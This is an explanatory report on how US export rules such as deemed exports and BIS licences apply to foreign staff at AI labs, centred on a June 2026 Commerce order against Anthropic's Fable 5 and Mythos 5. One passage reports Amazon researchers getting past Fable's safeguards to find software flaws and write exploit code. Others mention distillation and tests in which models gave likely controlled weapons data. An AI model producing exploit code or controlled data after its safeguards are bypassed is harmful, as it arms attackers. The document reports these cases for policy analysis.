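# Export-control tools for foreign researchers at AI labs: technology control plans, access logs and BIS licences

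## How US export law treats a foreign researcher at an AI lab

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which US law treats as an export to that person's country. The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades. AI labs are newer to the rule, and its drafters did not have large models in mind.

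Suppose a machine-learning researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen joins an AI lab in San Francisco on a work visa. In her first week, she asks for an account on an unreleased model. The lab's legal department must then determine whether the EAR cover the model, whether BIS controls it for her country, whether opening the account releases anything to her, whether the law counts her as a foreign person, and whether an exclusion takes the matter out of the regulations.

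### Whether the lab needs a licence

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the EAR cover everything of US origin, anything exported from the United States, and some foreign-made items that contain US parts or depend on US technology. They therefore cover a model that a lab trains in California.

An item can be covered by US export rules without needing a licence. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a code (an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN), a technical description and one or more reasons for control. An exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see which destinations require a licence. If no entry describes the item, the exporter can usually export it without one. BIS can still require a licence for a particular use or customer, for example by notifying one company in an "is-informed" letter that it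 now needs a licence for stated transactions.

The answer therefore depends on which country the law assigns to the researcher. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), it is the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so this is an export to Canada even though she was born in China. BIS's general policy is to use whichever status the person obtained last, so if she had later become a permanent resident of Singapore, the export would be to Singapore. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives an example in which the same transfer may need no licence if made to a Canadian in Canada, may trigger the deemed-export rule if made to a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden outright if made to a Russian in Russia.

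A release is an act that actually reveals technology or source code to someone, whether or not it involves a file. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's own researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways it can happen. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access is not one, since neither reveals the underlying technology. BIS also excluded object code from the deemed-export rule. Object code is the compiled form of a program, which a machine can run but a person cannot readily read. A foreign employee in the United States may therefore receive a compiled program in circumstances where its source code would need a licence.

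BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* count every foreign national in the US as a foreign person, including tourists and diplomats, except those who are US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) or protected persons such as refugees and people with asylum. A researcher on a work visa is therefore a foreign person. She stops being one on the day she receives a green card, and the lab may then show her anything under the EAR that it may show a citizen, even though her knowledge, contacts and family abroad have not changed.

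The EAR do not cover published information. Information is published if it is available to the public with no restriction on sharing it further, as on ordinary websites or in books and journals. A separate exclusion for fundamental research covers technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. A paper intended for a conference may well qualify, but an unreleased commercial model does not, because the lab is keeping it secret for proprietary reasons.

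The researcher is a foreign person, her country is Canada, the EAR cover the model, and no exclusion applies. The remaining questions are whether BIS controls what she will access, and whether she will access it in the legal sense. The answers differ for the model's weights, the code and methods behind the model, its use, and its outputs.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the learned numbers that anyone with the model's code needs to run it. Letting an employee work directly with the weights is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against the AI developer Anthropic. But as of December 2026 no entry on the Commerce Control List describes model weights as such.

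In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091, which for a while controlled the parameters, or weights, of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. That total included later fine-tuning but not collecting and curating the training data. A company needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. BIS would presume approval for 18 allied destinations, including Canada, and denial for the rest.

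BIS excluded three kinds of weights from the entry. The first was weights that a developer had already published. The second was published weights that someone had then trained further, using up to 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations or in some cases more. The third was the weights of closed models weaker than the best open one, because BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free to download. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the entry's threshold, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

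Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but they never had to. That month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler instructed enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips in overseas data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that ECCN 4E091 is among the parts removed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS also removed the companion provision that had extended the control to weights produced abroad with US chips. Accounts that date the rescission to May 2025,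 including the Harvard essay, are right about practice, but the entry was formally still in the regulations when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

Even if fully enforced, the entry would have changed little for the researcher in San Francisco, because BIS had exempted deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the listed allied destinations. It was meant to control where copies of the weights were stored. Now that the entry is gone, a lab can let a Canadian colleague work on the weights without a licence unless some other control applies, such as an is-informed letter.

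The removal of 4E091 also leaves no list entry to settle whether model weights are technology, which the deemed-export rule covers, or object code, which it does not. The letter E in 4E091 marked them as technology. But weights resemble object code in that a machine executes them and a person learns almost nothing by reading the file, so a lab that wanted to resist a future control on its staff could argue that they fall outside the rule. The counter-argument is that weights are the valuable part of the model, and BIS said in 2025 that architectures and supporting code are often public or much easier to reconstruct.

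### Source code and training methods

The deemed-export rule names source code, so showing it to a foreign colleague is clearly a release, though the lab may not need a licence for it. ECCN 4E091 covered model weights but did not necessarily extend to a model's architecture or the code around it, and nothing has replaced it. The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and controls on that information generally follow controls on the item. Because there is no entry for frontier models, there is none for the methods used to train them.

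This result is odd if the worry is that a rival country will catch up. A researcher who understands how a lab trained its best model can take that knowledge with her, without a storage device, and apply it to the next model. Under the list as it stands in December 2026, that knowledge is among the least controlled things at the lab, unless it also bears on some other listed item.

### Using the model

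The researcher asked only for an account, so she will type prompts and read replies but will not see the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard essay argues that this is not a release of the model. It relies mainly on BIS's 2016 position that potential access reveals nothing, and on BIS's practice of treating cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the older guidance, in which BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS took a similar approach in the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted the weights but imposed no new limits on using a model through an application or programming interface.

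Labs can rely less on BIS's 2016 position because two actions in 2026 showed that the agency is willing to depart from it. The June order rested on the opposite view and barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Commerce withdrew both the order and the view 18 days later, and no court ruled on the view. Then in November BIS began to require licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. WilmerHale reads this as a significant exception to the old guidance. The firm also points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority from Congress to regulate remote access. Of the two actions, only the June order applied to a foreign employee of a US company using a US model in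 California, because it covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

The argument is also limited inside a lab, because it applies to a customer using a chat window. A researcher who fine-tunes the model, or studies how the network represents a concept, is handling the weights, so they have probably already been released to her.

### What the model produces

A single reply from the model can be an export even if the researcher's use of the model is not. If the researcher asks about a radar component, for example, and the answer contains controlled information, the lab has released that information to a foreign person.

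Technology under the EAR is information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether an engineer or a machine composed it. Just Security gives the example of a missile-guidance schematic, which is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that a model's outputs can be controlled technology. The Harvard essay grants that this theory avoids the difficulty over release, since the user plainly receives each output. But the essay adds that the theory covers only particular answers given to particular people. It is a weak basis for barring someone from the whole model, because answers the model has not yet given are only potential access.

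The exclusion for published information will often cover a model's answers, since models learn largely from public text. An answer that restates a textbook is as free of export controls as the textbook. Just Security gives three reasons why the exclusion will not always apply.

- A model can combine scattered public facts, or extrapolate from them, into something that no source contained.
- Some of the training data may never have met the legal test for publication.
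- A reply to one user is not itself a publication, even when the model is open to everyone.

The first reason is the strongest but also the hardest to apply, because someone has to establish that a given answer goes beyond everything already published. According to Just Security, classifying technical information takes hours of expert time, so no lab can do it for each reply.

The available evidence on how often models produce such material is a set of tests by the Law Reform Institute, the organisation behind the Just Security article. The institute worked with a specialist who had classified items for the State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the stricter rules for weapons and weapons data. They put questions to publicly available models from four leading US developers, across several categories of the US Munitions List, and judged whether the answers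 would likely qualify as controlled technical data. Every model produced such information in at least one category. The questions were straightforward and did not use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

The Institute presents this as a proof of concept. It did not measure how often the models produced controlled data, and nobody built the items to check whether the information was correct. Correctness also matters legally, because it is hard to call a design "necessary" for making something if the thing would not work. The Institute withheld the categories it tested to avoid publishing a guide, so outsiders cannot check the specialist's judgement, which is itself a prediction of how the State Department would rule. The tests covered only weapons data, so the argument for dual-use technology under the EAR depends on the similar wording of the two definitions.

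Models in internal use may lack the safeguards that developers add before release, and they may be more capable than the public versions, so a foreign employee with early access is using the version most likely to give an answer containing export-controlled information. Under Just Security's analysis, the lab would probably be responsible for that answer because it built the system and decided who could use it. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the lab would not automatically escape liability if an employee tricked the model into answering.

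### The stricter rules for weapons data

The ITAR is stricter than the EAR in deciding which countries a controlled answer is exported to. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States is an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. For the researcher born in China, that means both Canada and China, and China is under a US arms embargo. The same answer from the model could therefore be an export only to Canada under the EAR but to both countries under the ITAR.

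The ITAR also exempt less information than the EAR. Under the ITAR, information enters the "public domain" only through listed channels, such as bookshop sales, public libraries and university research of the kind that is ordinarily published. Material on a public website can therefore count as published under the EAR and still be controlled under the ITAR. The ITAR also treat a defence service as an export, so helping a foreign person with a weapon can be a violation wherever the help takes place. Most of what an AI lab does has nothing to do with the Munitions List, so its lawyers will consult the EAR first, but a general-purpose model can be used for work covered by either set of rules.

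### Diversion

All of these rules are meant to prevent diversion, the passing of technology from a permitted user to a forbidden user, country or purpose. A licence or an exemption determines who may have the technology, but a permitted user could still pass it on.

BIS observed in the AI Diffusion Rule that once someone takes model weights out of a lab, they can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantly, and it saw some risk even with a trusted company in an allied country. An outside hacker or a staff member could steal the weights. Controlled technology can also move through subsidiaries. BIS cited reports that Chinese firms had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions, and it warned cloud providers that a US subsidiary could train a powerful model on rented machines and hand the weights to its foreign parent.

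Information can also leave a lab without anyone taking the weights. In distillation, a group sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign labs, including China's DeepSeek, have extracted its models' capabilities this way. A person with a legitimate account can also pass on individual outputs, and a researcher can describe a training method to a former colleague or take it to her next job.

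The deemed-export rule applies to these routes only at the moment of release, and only on the basis of the recipient's nationality. If a US citizen on the same team copied the same files to a private drive and sent them to Shanghai, that would be an ordinary export, and a crime if the files needed a licence and he knew it. But the deemed-export rule would not have led the lab to screen him before he had access.

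## The case for barring foreign nationals, and the June 2026 order

Anyone who can reach a model's weights may be able to copy them, and once a copy is in another country, nobody can get it back. Some officials and legislators conclude that the government should bar foreign nationals from sensitive technology altogether instead of deciding which ones to trust. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic took this approach.

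### The argument for exclusion

The argument is that a lab that wrongly turns away a trustworthy researcher loses her work but can hire her next year, whereas the loss is permanent if it wrongly trusts a spy and gives him access to the weights. The lobbyist Hoefer (2026) wrote in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". He was explaining why a government might restrict a dangerous model without waiting to find out whether other models can already do the same things, not calling for the exclusion of foreign staff.

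The second step in the argument is that researchers can be coerced. In January 2026 eleven US senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the department's national laboratories. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, they argued that Chinese law obliges every citizen to support the state's intelligence work, and that Beijing's intimidation of people overseas makes even proper vetting insufficient. On this view, a researcher with no wish to spy may still give way when the police visit her parents. Vetting examines a person's past, so it cannot rule out pressure that begins after she is hired.

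The senators also said the Energy Department could not vet so many applicants, especially as China increasingly hides or plays down people's ties to the Communist Party. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received clearance to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year. An AI lab would have far fewer people to vet if it focused on those who can move the model weights. But a foreign intelligence service would most want to fill those jobs, and it would send someone with a clean record.

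A flat rule is also quick to apply. A lab needs to know only each employee's citizenship and immigration status, much of which US employers must already check before they hire. Judging whether a particular model adds to what an adversary can already do is much harder, because it requires up-to-date knowledge of models worldwide. Hoefer questions whether the responsible agencies have that knowledge, and expects them to drift towards broad controls because those are easier to run, whether or not they are right.

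Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News in October 2026, "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," and mentioned a company's research plans, partners and competitors. A lab could fully secure its model weights and still lose this kind of knowledge, along with its training methods, which current export rules barely control. If that is the main worry, denying foreign staff access to the weights is not enough, and the case for keeping them out of the building is stronger.

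These points do not all support the same ban. Coercion is a reason to exclude citizens of countries that coerce their people abroad, but not Britons, for example. The permanence of a leak is a reason to be careful with everyone, including US citizens. The case for barring all foreigners therefore needs a further premise, such as that nationality is a poor guide to a person's ties. Under the EAR, the Chinese-born researcher with a Canadian passport counts as Canadian, so she would be covered by a rule against all foreign persons but not by one against Chinese nationals. However, the same premise also weakens the case for the wider rule, because a green card would exempt her from it without changing her ties.

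### Who would bar whom

Trump administration officials floated the broadest version of the idea, which was to bar foreign employees of US labs from frontier models (the most capable ones). The proposal made no distinction between allies and adversaries. Industry pushback kept it out of the executive order on AI that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026. The Information broke this story, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* relays it without naming the officials. The Information's headline *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* indicates that the proposal alarmed other companies once Commerce had acted against Anthropic.

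At least one official also defended the breadth of the June order after it was issued. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had asked for an exemption for British people and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to a repost in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). Presumably the official thought that any exempt country would become a route to the others. But Commerce exempted some foreign staff ten days later.

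The eleven senators would exclude only Chinese citizens, and only from government laboratories. According to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on a committee that oversees export controls, wrote to officials in June about protecting model weights from theft by China or other adversaries. Nothing in the report indicates that he asked for a ban on foreign staff.

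It is harder to tell whether Humans First supports a ban. The conservative-led group wants stronger limits on AI, and in October 2026 it published a platform called "America First AI Policy". Gold (2026) reported its proposals for export controls and visa restrictions in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Visa restrictions would keep some researchers from ever joining a US lab, so they could have much the same effect as a ban on access. Two weeks later Casiano (2026), in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*, reported Kremer's warning about foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google. She complained that the federal government supervises these companies too little, but in her reported remarks she did not ask for all foreigners to be removed. The best-known recent case in the coverage is also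 a poor argument for a nationality ban, because the OpenAI engineer arrested that month was a lawful permanent resident and so not a foreign person under the EAR.

### Bans at NASA and the Energy Department's laboratories

NASA already excludes people by nationality. Since 2011 Congress has forbidden the agency to spend money on bilateral projects with China without special approval, under the Wolf Amendment. In September 2025 NASA cut off Chinese nationals with US visas from its buildings, materials and computer networks. Some had been working on NASA projects as contractors or student researchers.

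The senators' proposal would do something similar at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. They linked it to the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up AI development that Trump ordered the department to start in late 2025. They could also cite a House investigation, published that December, which counted 2,000 Chinese citizens inside the laboratories and more than 4,000 papers co-written with Chinese institutions. The 3,200 clearances of 2024 exclude Chinese-born permanent residents, which The Tribune takes as a sign that the real number is higher. Taken literally, a ban on "Chinese citizens" would cover green card holders who have kept their Chinese nationality, whom Commerce cannot restrict under the deemed-export rule.

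Both examples concern one country, which makes them much narrower than the order against Anthropic. They also rest on a government agency's power to decide who enters its own facilities and uses its own network, which it can do without showing that anything has been exported. Commerce does not run Anthropic's offices, so to keep foreign staff and customers away from a private company's product, it had to describe their access as an export. Most of the legal dispute over the June order comes from that step.

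### The order of 12 June

The executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a new frontier model up to 30 days before release. In the order, Trump expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. The following week Anthropic released Fable 5, the first of its Mythos class models for the general public. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable to block such work.

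Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got round those safeguards. They used Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute over how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find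 the same flaws without any jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company that "until further notice" it must apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model, according to the text that News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces from Bloomberg. He specified that the requirement covered deemed exports, every destination and any "foreign person" wherever located. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence.

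Formally, then, this was a licence requirement and not a prohibition. In practice it worked as a ban, because Anthropic had no licences and roughly 90 minutes to comply. It was an is-informed letter, a type of notice that takes effect at once and needs no public rulemaking. Lutnick cited two powers:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS can require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries.
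- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Anthropic had, by its own count, deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not check their nationality in real time, so the only safe course was to switch both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. An employer can quickly apply a flat nationality rule to its employees because it knows their status, but applying the rule to customers required information that Anthropic had never collected.

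The order expressly covered Anthropic's own staff, many of whom are foreign nationals (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). The legal definition of a foreign person excludes green-card holders, but the other foreign nationals on staff had to stop using the models their colleagues were working on. Nearly a week later, many employees still did not know why, according to a New York Times report summarised in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Rozenshtein observed that cutting off these employees might remove some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

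### Negotiation and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, first by video and then, on 15 June, at the Commerce Department. On 26 June Lutnick released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The foreign staff went without permission to use Mythos for 14 days and Fable for 18.

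In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The company also trained a new safety classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, checked the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so, promised no hearing or appeal, and did not disclose the commitments' detailed terms.

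None of the three commitments mentions foreign staff, and the published fix was to the software. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether foreign researchers are dangerous. The public reason for the order was that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and a US citizen can use such a method as easily as a foreigner. No official publicly accused any Anthropic employee of leaking anything. The order seems to have covered foreign staff because the standard wording of an export licence requirement includes deemed exports.

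The government may have had another motive. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. That fear would explain a ban on foreign access better than the jailbreak does, although it would still apply more to outside users than to staff. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. Others suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

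### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Legal critics of the order mostly accept that Commerce can control model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights alone would not have affected customers. To cover customers, Commerce had to treat their use of the model as an export, which it had never done.

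The main objection is that using a model through a chat window reveals none of its technology and so releases nothing. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says BIS took this view of cloud software in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on them widely, and BIS had left them on its website. Mayer Brown also says Lutnick named no item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, as the legal definition of technology requires. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, as a sign that BIS lacked the power.

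This last point is suggestive, but the government could answer that Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that is in doubt. On the main objection, the Harvard Law Review essay expects Commerce to rely on distillation, arguing that if a foreign company can build a rough copy of a model by asking it enough questions, then letting the company ask them is much the same as handing over the model. The essay replies that a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. BIS still leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule, so the essay concludes that the mere possibility of extraction is not enough.

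The analogy is good but not decisive, because Anthropic's complaints about foreign labs suggest that distillation is more than a remote possibility. Still, that risk would be a much better reason to limit bulk use, or to restrict customers who behave like distillers, than to bar one employee who wants help with her code.

Commerce's second possible defence is that a model's outputs can be controlled technology, a theory that Rozenshtein thinks arguably covers answers that would help with a cyberattack. The government would then have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers and that only a complete bar would be enough. The legal question would become a factual one about how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. The defence would also fit the actual order poorly, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any category of output.

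Anthropic could also have claimed the exclusion for published software, since it had offered Fable to the general public. The Harvard essay considers this plausible. But Anthropic would struggle to argue that it had distributed the model widely while also making the main objection, that its users never receive the model.

The law looks different for employees who work directly with the weights, and the essay excludes them from its analysis of whether access is a release. If a future administration limited an order to lab employees with access to weights, most of the objections about cloud computing would no longer apply. The administration's lawyers would still have to address the unsettled question of whether weights are object code and find a legal basis for requiring the licence.

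### Whether a rule about certain countries can support a worldwide bar

The first basis Lutnick cited, section 744.22, concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Freifeld of Reuters, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in such countries could deploy the models or obtain them by diversion. But the order applied equally to Canadians, Japanese and Russians. Mayer Brown calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent". The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

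The order was also unlike the usual is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. They often come shortly before a public rule on the same subject.

The government's best argument is that the section is about diversion, which usually happens through intermediaries. A Chinese intelligence officer can use a front company in a friendly country or recruit somebody who already has an account, without logging in from China or using a Chinese passport. If Commerce cannot tell in advance which foreign users will pass the model on, it can require a licence from all of them and examine the applications one by one. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual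 basis for seeing a risk.

But this reasoning has no obvious limit. Almost any item could reach China through a third country, so the section would always allow a worldwide control, and its list of countries would serve no purpose. In addition, the power is to require a licence for specific exports, and a judge would have to decide whether everything sent to every foreigner in the world counts as specific.

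### Whether Commerce followed the process for interim controls

The second basis, section 4817, was written for new technologies that no list covers yet. Its text partly supports the government, because its examples of interim controls include informing a person that a licence is required, which is what Lutnick did. But the section applies to technology that the government has already identified as emerging and essential to national security, through an interagency process with public notice. Nothing suggests that this process took place, and the order came days after Fable's release.

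At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said the departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. That may well be right for a letter based on section 744.22 alone. It does not settle the matter for section 4817, because the disputed process there comes before the letter and concerns whether the technology qualifies.

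Commerce had more conventional options. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify which technical characteristics of a model cause concern and publish them under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List for items that need a control before a permanent entry is ready. All developers would then know where the threshold lay. This would have taken longer than sending a letter, and a government that believed it faced an imminent threat might reasonably have sent a letter first. That would justify a short order followed by a rule, but Commerce withdrew the order without publishing a rule.

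### The questions from Congress

On 18 June, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for a reply by 26 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which powers he was relying on, whether he had followed the process in section 4817, and what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk. They asked whether other models had the same abilities, including open-weight models that anyone can download, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they had given it a chance to fix the flaw, what it would take to lift the restriction, and whether other developers would receive similar letters.

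No written reply appears to be public. Kessler's testimony in July answered a few of the questions in part:

- **The evidence:** Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, and he attributed the decision to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
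- **The process:** He said that no interagency review had taken place.
- **Future orders:** He expected the government to make more rules on frontier models. He also said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary scheme.

The last answer matters most for labs that employ foreign researchers. Kessler presented the June order as something BIS could do again, though he told another member that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. His testimony did not make clear whether rival models had posed the same danger or when the administration first contacted Anthropic. Sacks said Anthropic had refused an earlier request to fix or withdraw Fable, while a person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first made contact on the day of the order.

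### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The litigation-technology company had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction against its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company argues that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. It also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from sanctions law on free-speech grounds. That protection is in a different statute from the one Lutnick cited, so this second argument challenges the order less directly.

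Legion's legal challenge was difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. A plaintiff can still argue that an official acted wholly outside his powers or violated the Constitution, but courts are reluctant to accept the first argument when the statute is ambiguous. Rozenshtein thought the order's legal framework was at least plausible on its face, even though he doubted that remote use is an export.

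Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. News coverage stops at the filing, so it is unclear whether the suit is still pending. The withdrawal gave the government an obvious reason to ask for dismissal, since the judge no longer had an order to vacate. Legion could respond that a defendant should not escape judgment by stopping the challenged conduct just after being sued, particularly when Lutnick had kept the right to resume it.

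## Technology control plans

The June order cut off all of Anthropic's foreign employees, whatever their jobs. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities usually manage foreign staff with a technology control plan, a written document that sets out who may access controlled technology, what safeguards apply and what records must be kept. Supporters think AI labs could use such plans to keep nearly all of their foreign researchers at work.

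A technology control plan keeps people without a licence away from controlled material, so that they can do the rest of their jobs without breaking the law. The organisation must still obtain a licence for any release that needs one, however good its procedures are.

### Where the plans come from

According to the U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan*, a guidance page for contractors, the government introduced these plans to make companies cleared for classified work control what their foreign employees and visitors could access. The requirement first appeared in the industrial security manual for those companies. The State Department's ITAR later repeated it, partly as a reminder and partly to speed up licence decisions on foreign hires.

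Under the current federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a cleared contractor needs a technology control plan if it employs foreign nationals or hosts them for long visits, unless the agency that supervises its security decides that the contractor's existing procedures are adequate. The plan has to cover all export-controlled information at the site, including unclassified information.

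BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six elements that the agency looks for when a technology control plan has to support a licence application. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), every applicant for a deemed-export licence must upload their plan and explain how it will keep the technology from unauthorised foreign persons. An AI lab that has no clearance for classified work and applies for no licences therefore seems to have no general duty to write a plan.

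Universities tend to write a separate plan for each research project. Ohio University's *Technology Control Plan (TCP)* calls for the name and nationality of every participant, and for security measures that continue after the project ends. A company with hundreds of foreign employees would find this unwieldy. The Army page suggests a single general plan, with an annex for each foreign employee that states what that person may see. Co-workers also receive the annex and must confirm that they understand it, since they are the most likely to show the employee something restricted by mistake.

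### BIS's six elements at an AI lab

BIS lists six elements of a technology control plan: management commitment, a physical security plan, an information security plan, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. It gives them only as headings, so a lab would have to decide what each one means for its own work.

Management commitment requires someone senior enough to stop a project. The Defense Security Service, the Pentagon's former supervisor of contractor security, offered companies a *Sample Technology Control Plan (TCP)* with signature lines for a senior manager, the company's security officer and a government official. At an AI lab, that manager would need the authority to refuse a research lead who wants to add a tester a week before a launch.

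For physical security, the sample plan suggests escorts, separate work areas and badges that identify foreign nationals. Little of an AI lab's technology is tied to a room, but employees can still learn about it from conversations and each other's screens. BIS justifies its review of foreign employees by saying there is "no more effective way" to disclose know-how than to work side by side. A lab might therefore give the team that tests models for weapons knowledge its own room and meetings.

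The plan would rely mainly on information security. The lab would give each employee an account that opens only what the plan allows, with separate permissions for model weights, unreleased models and the results of sensitive tests. An internal AI assistant that can search company files would need the same limits, or an employee could use it to get the contents of a document she cannot open. In other industries, a record of who opened which file is usually enough. Just Security argues that AI labs should also record employees' prompts and the model's outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

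Personnel screening determines who receives which permissions. It can range from a check of immigration status to a close look at someone's foreign contacts and finances.

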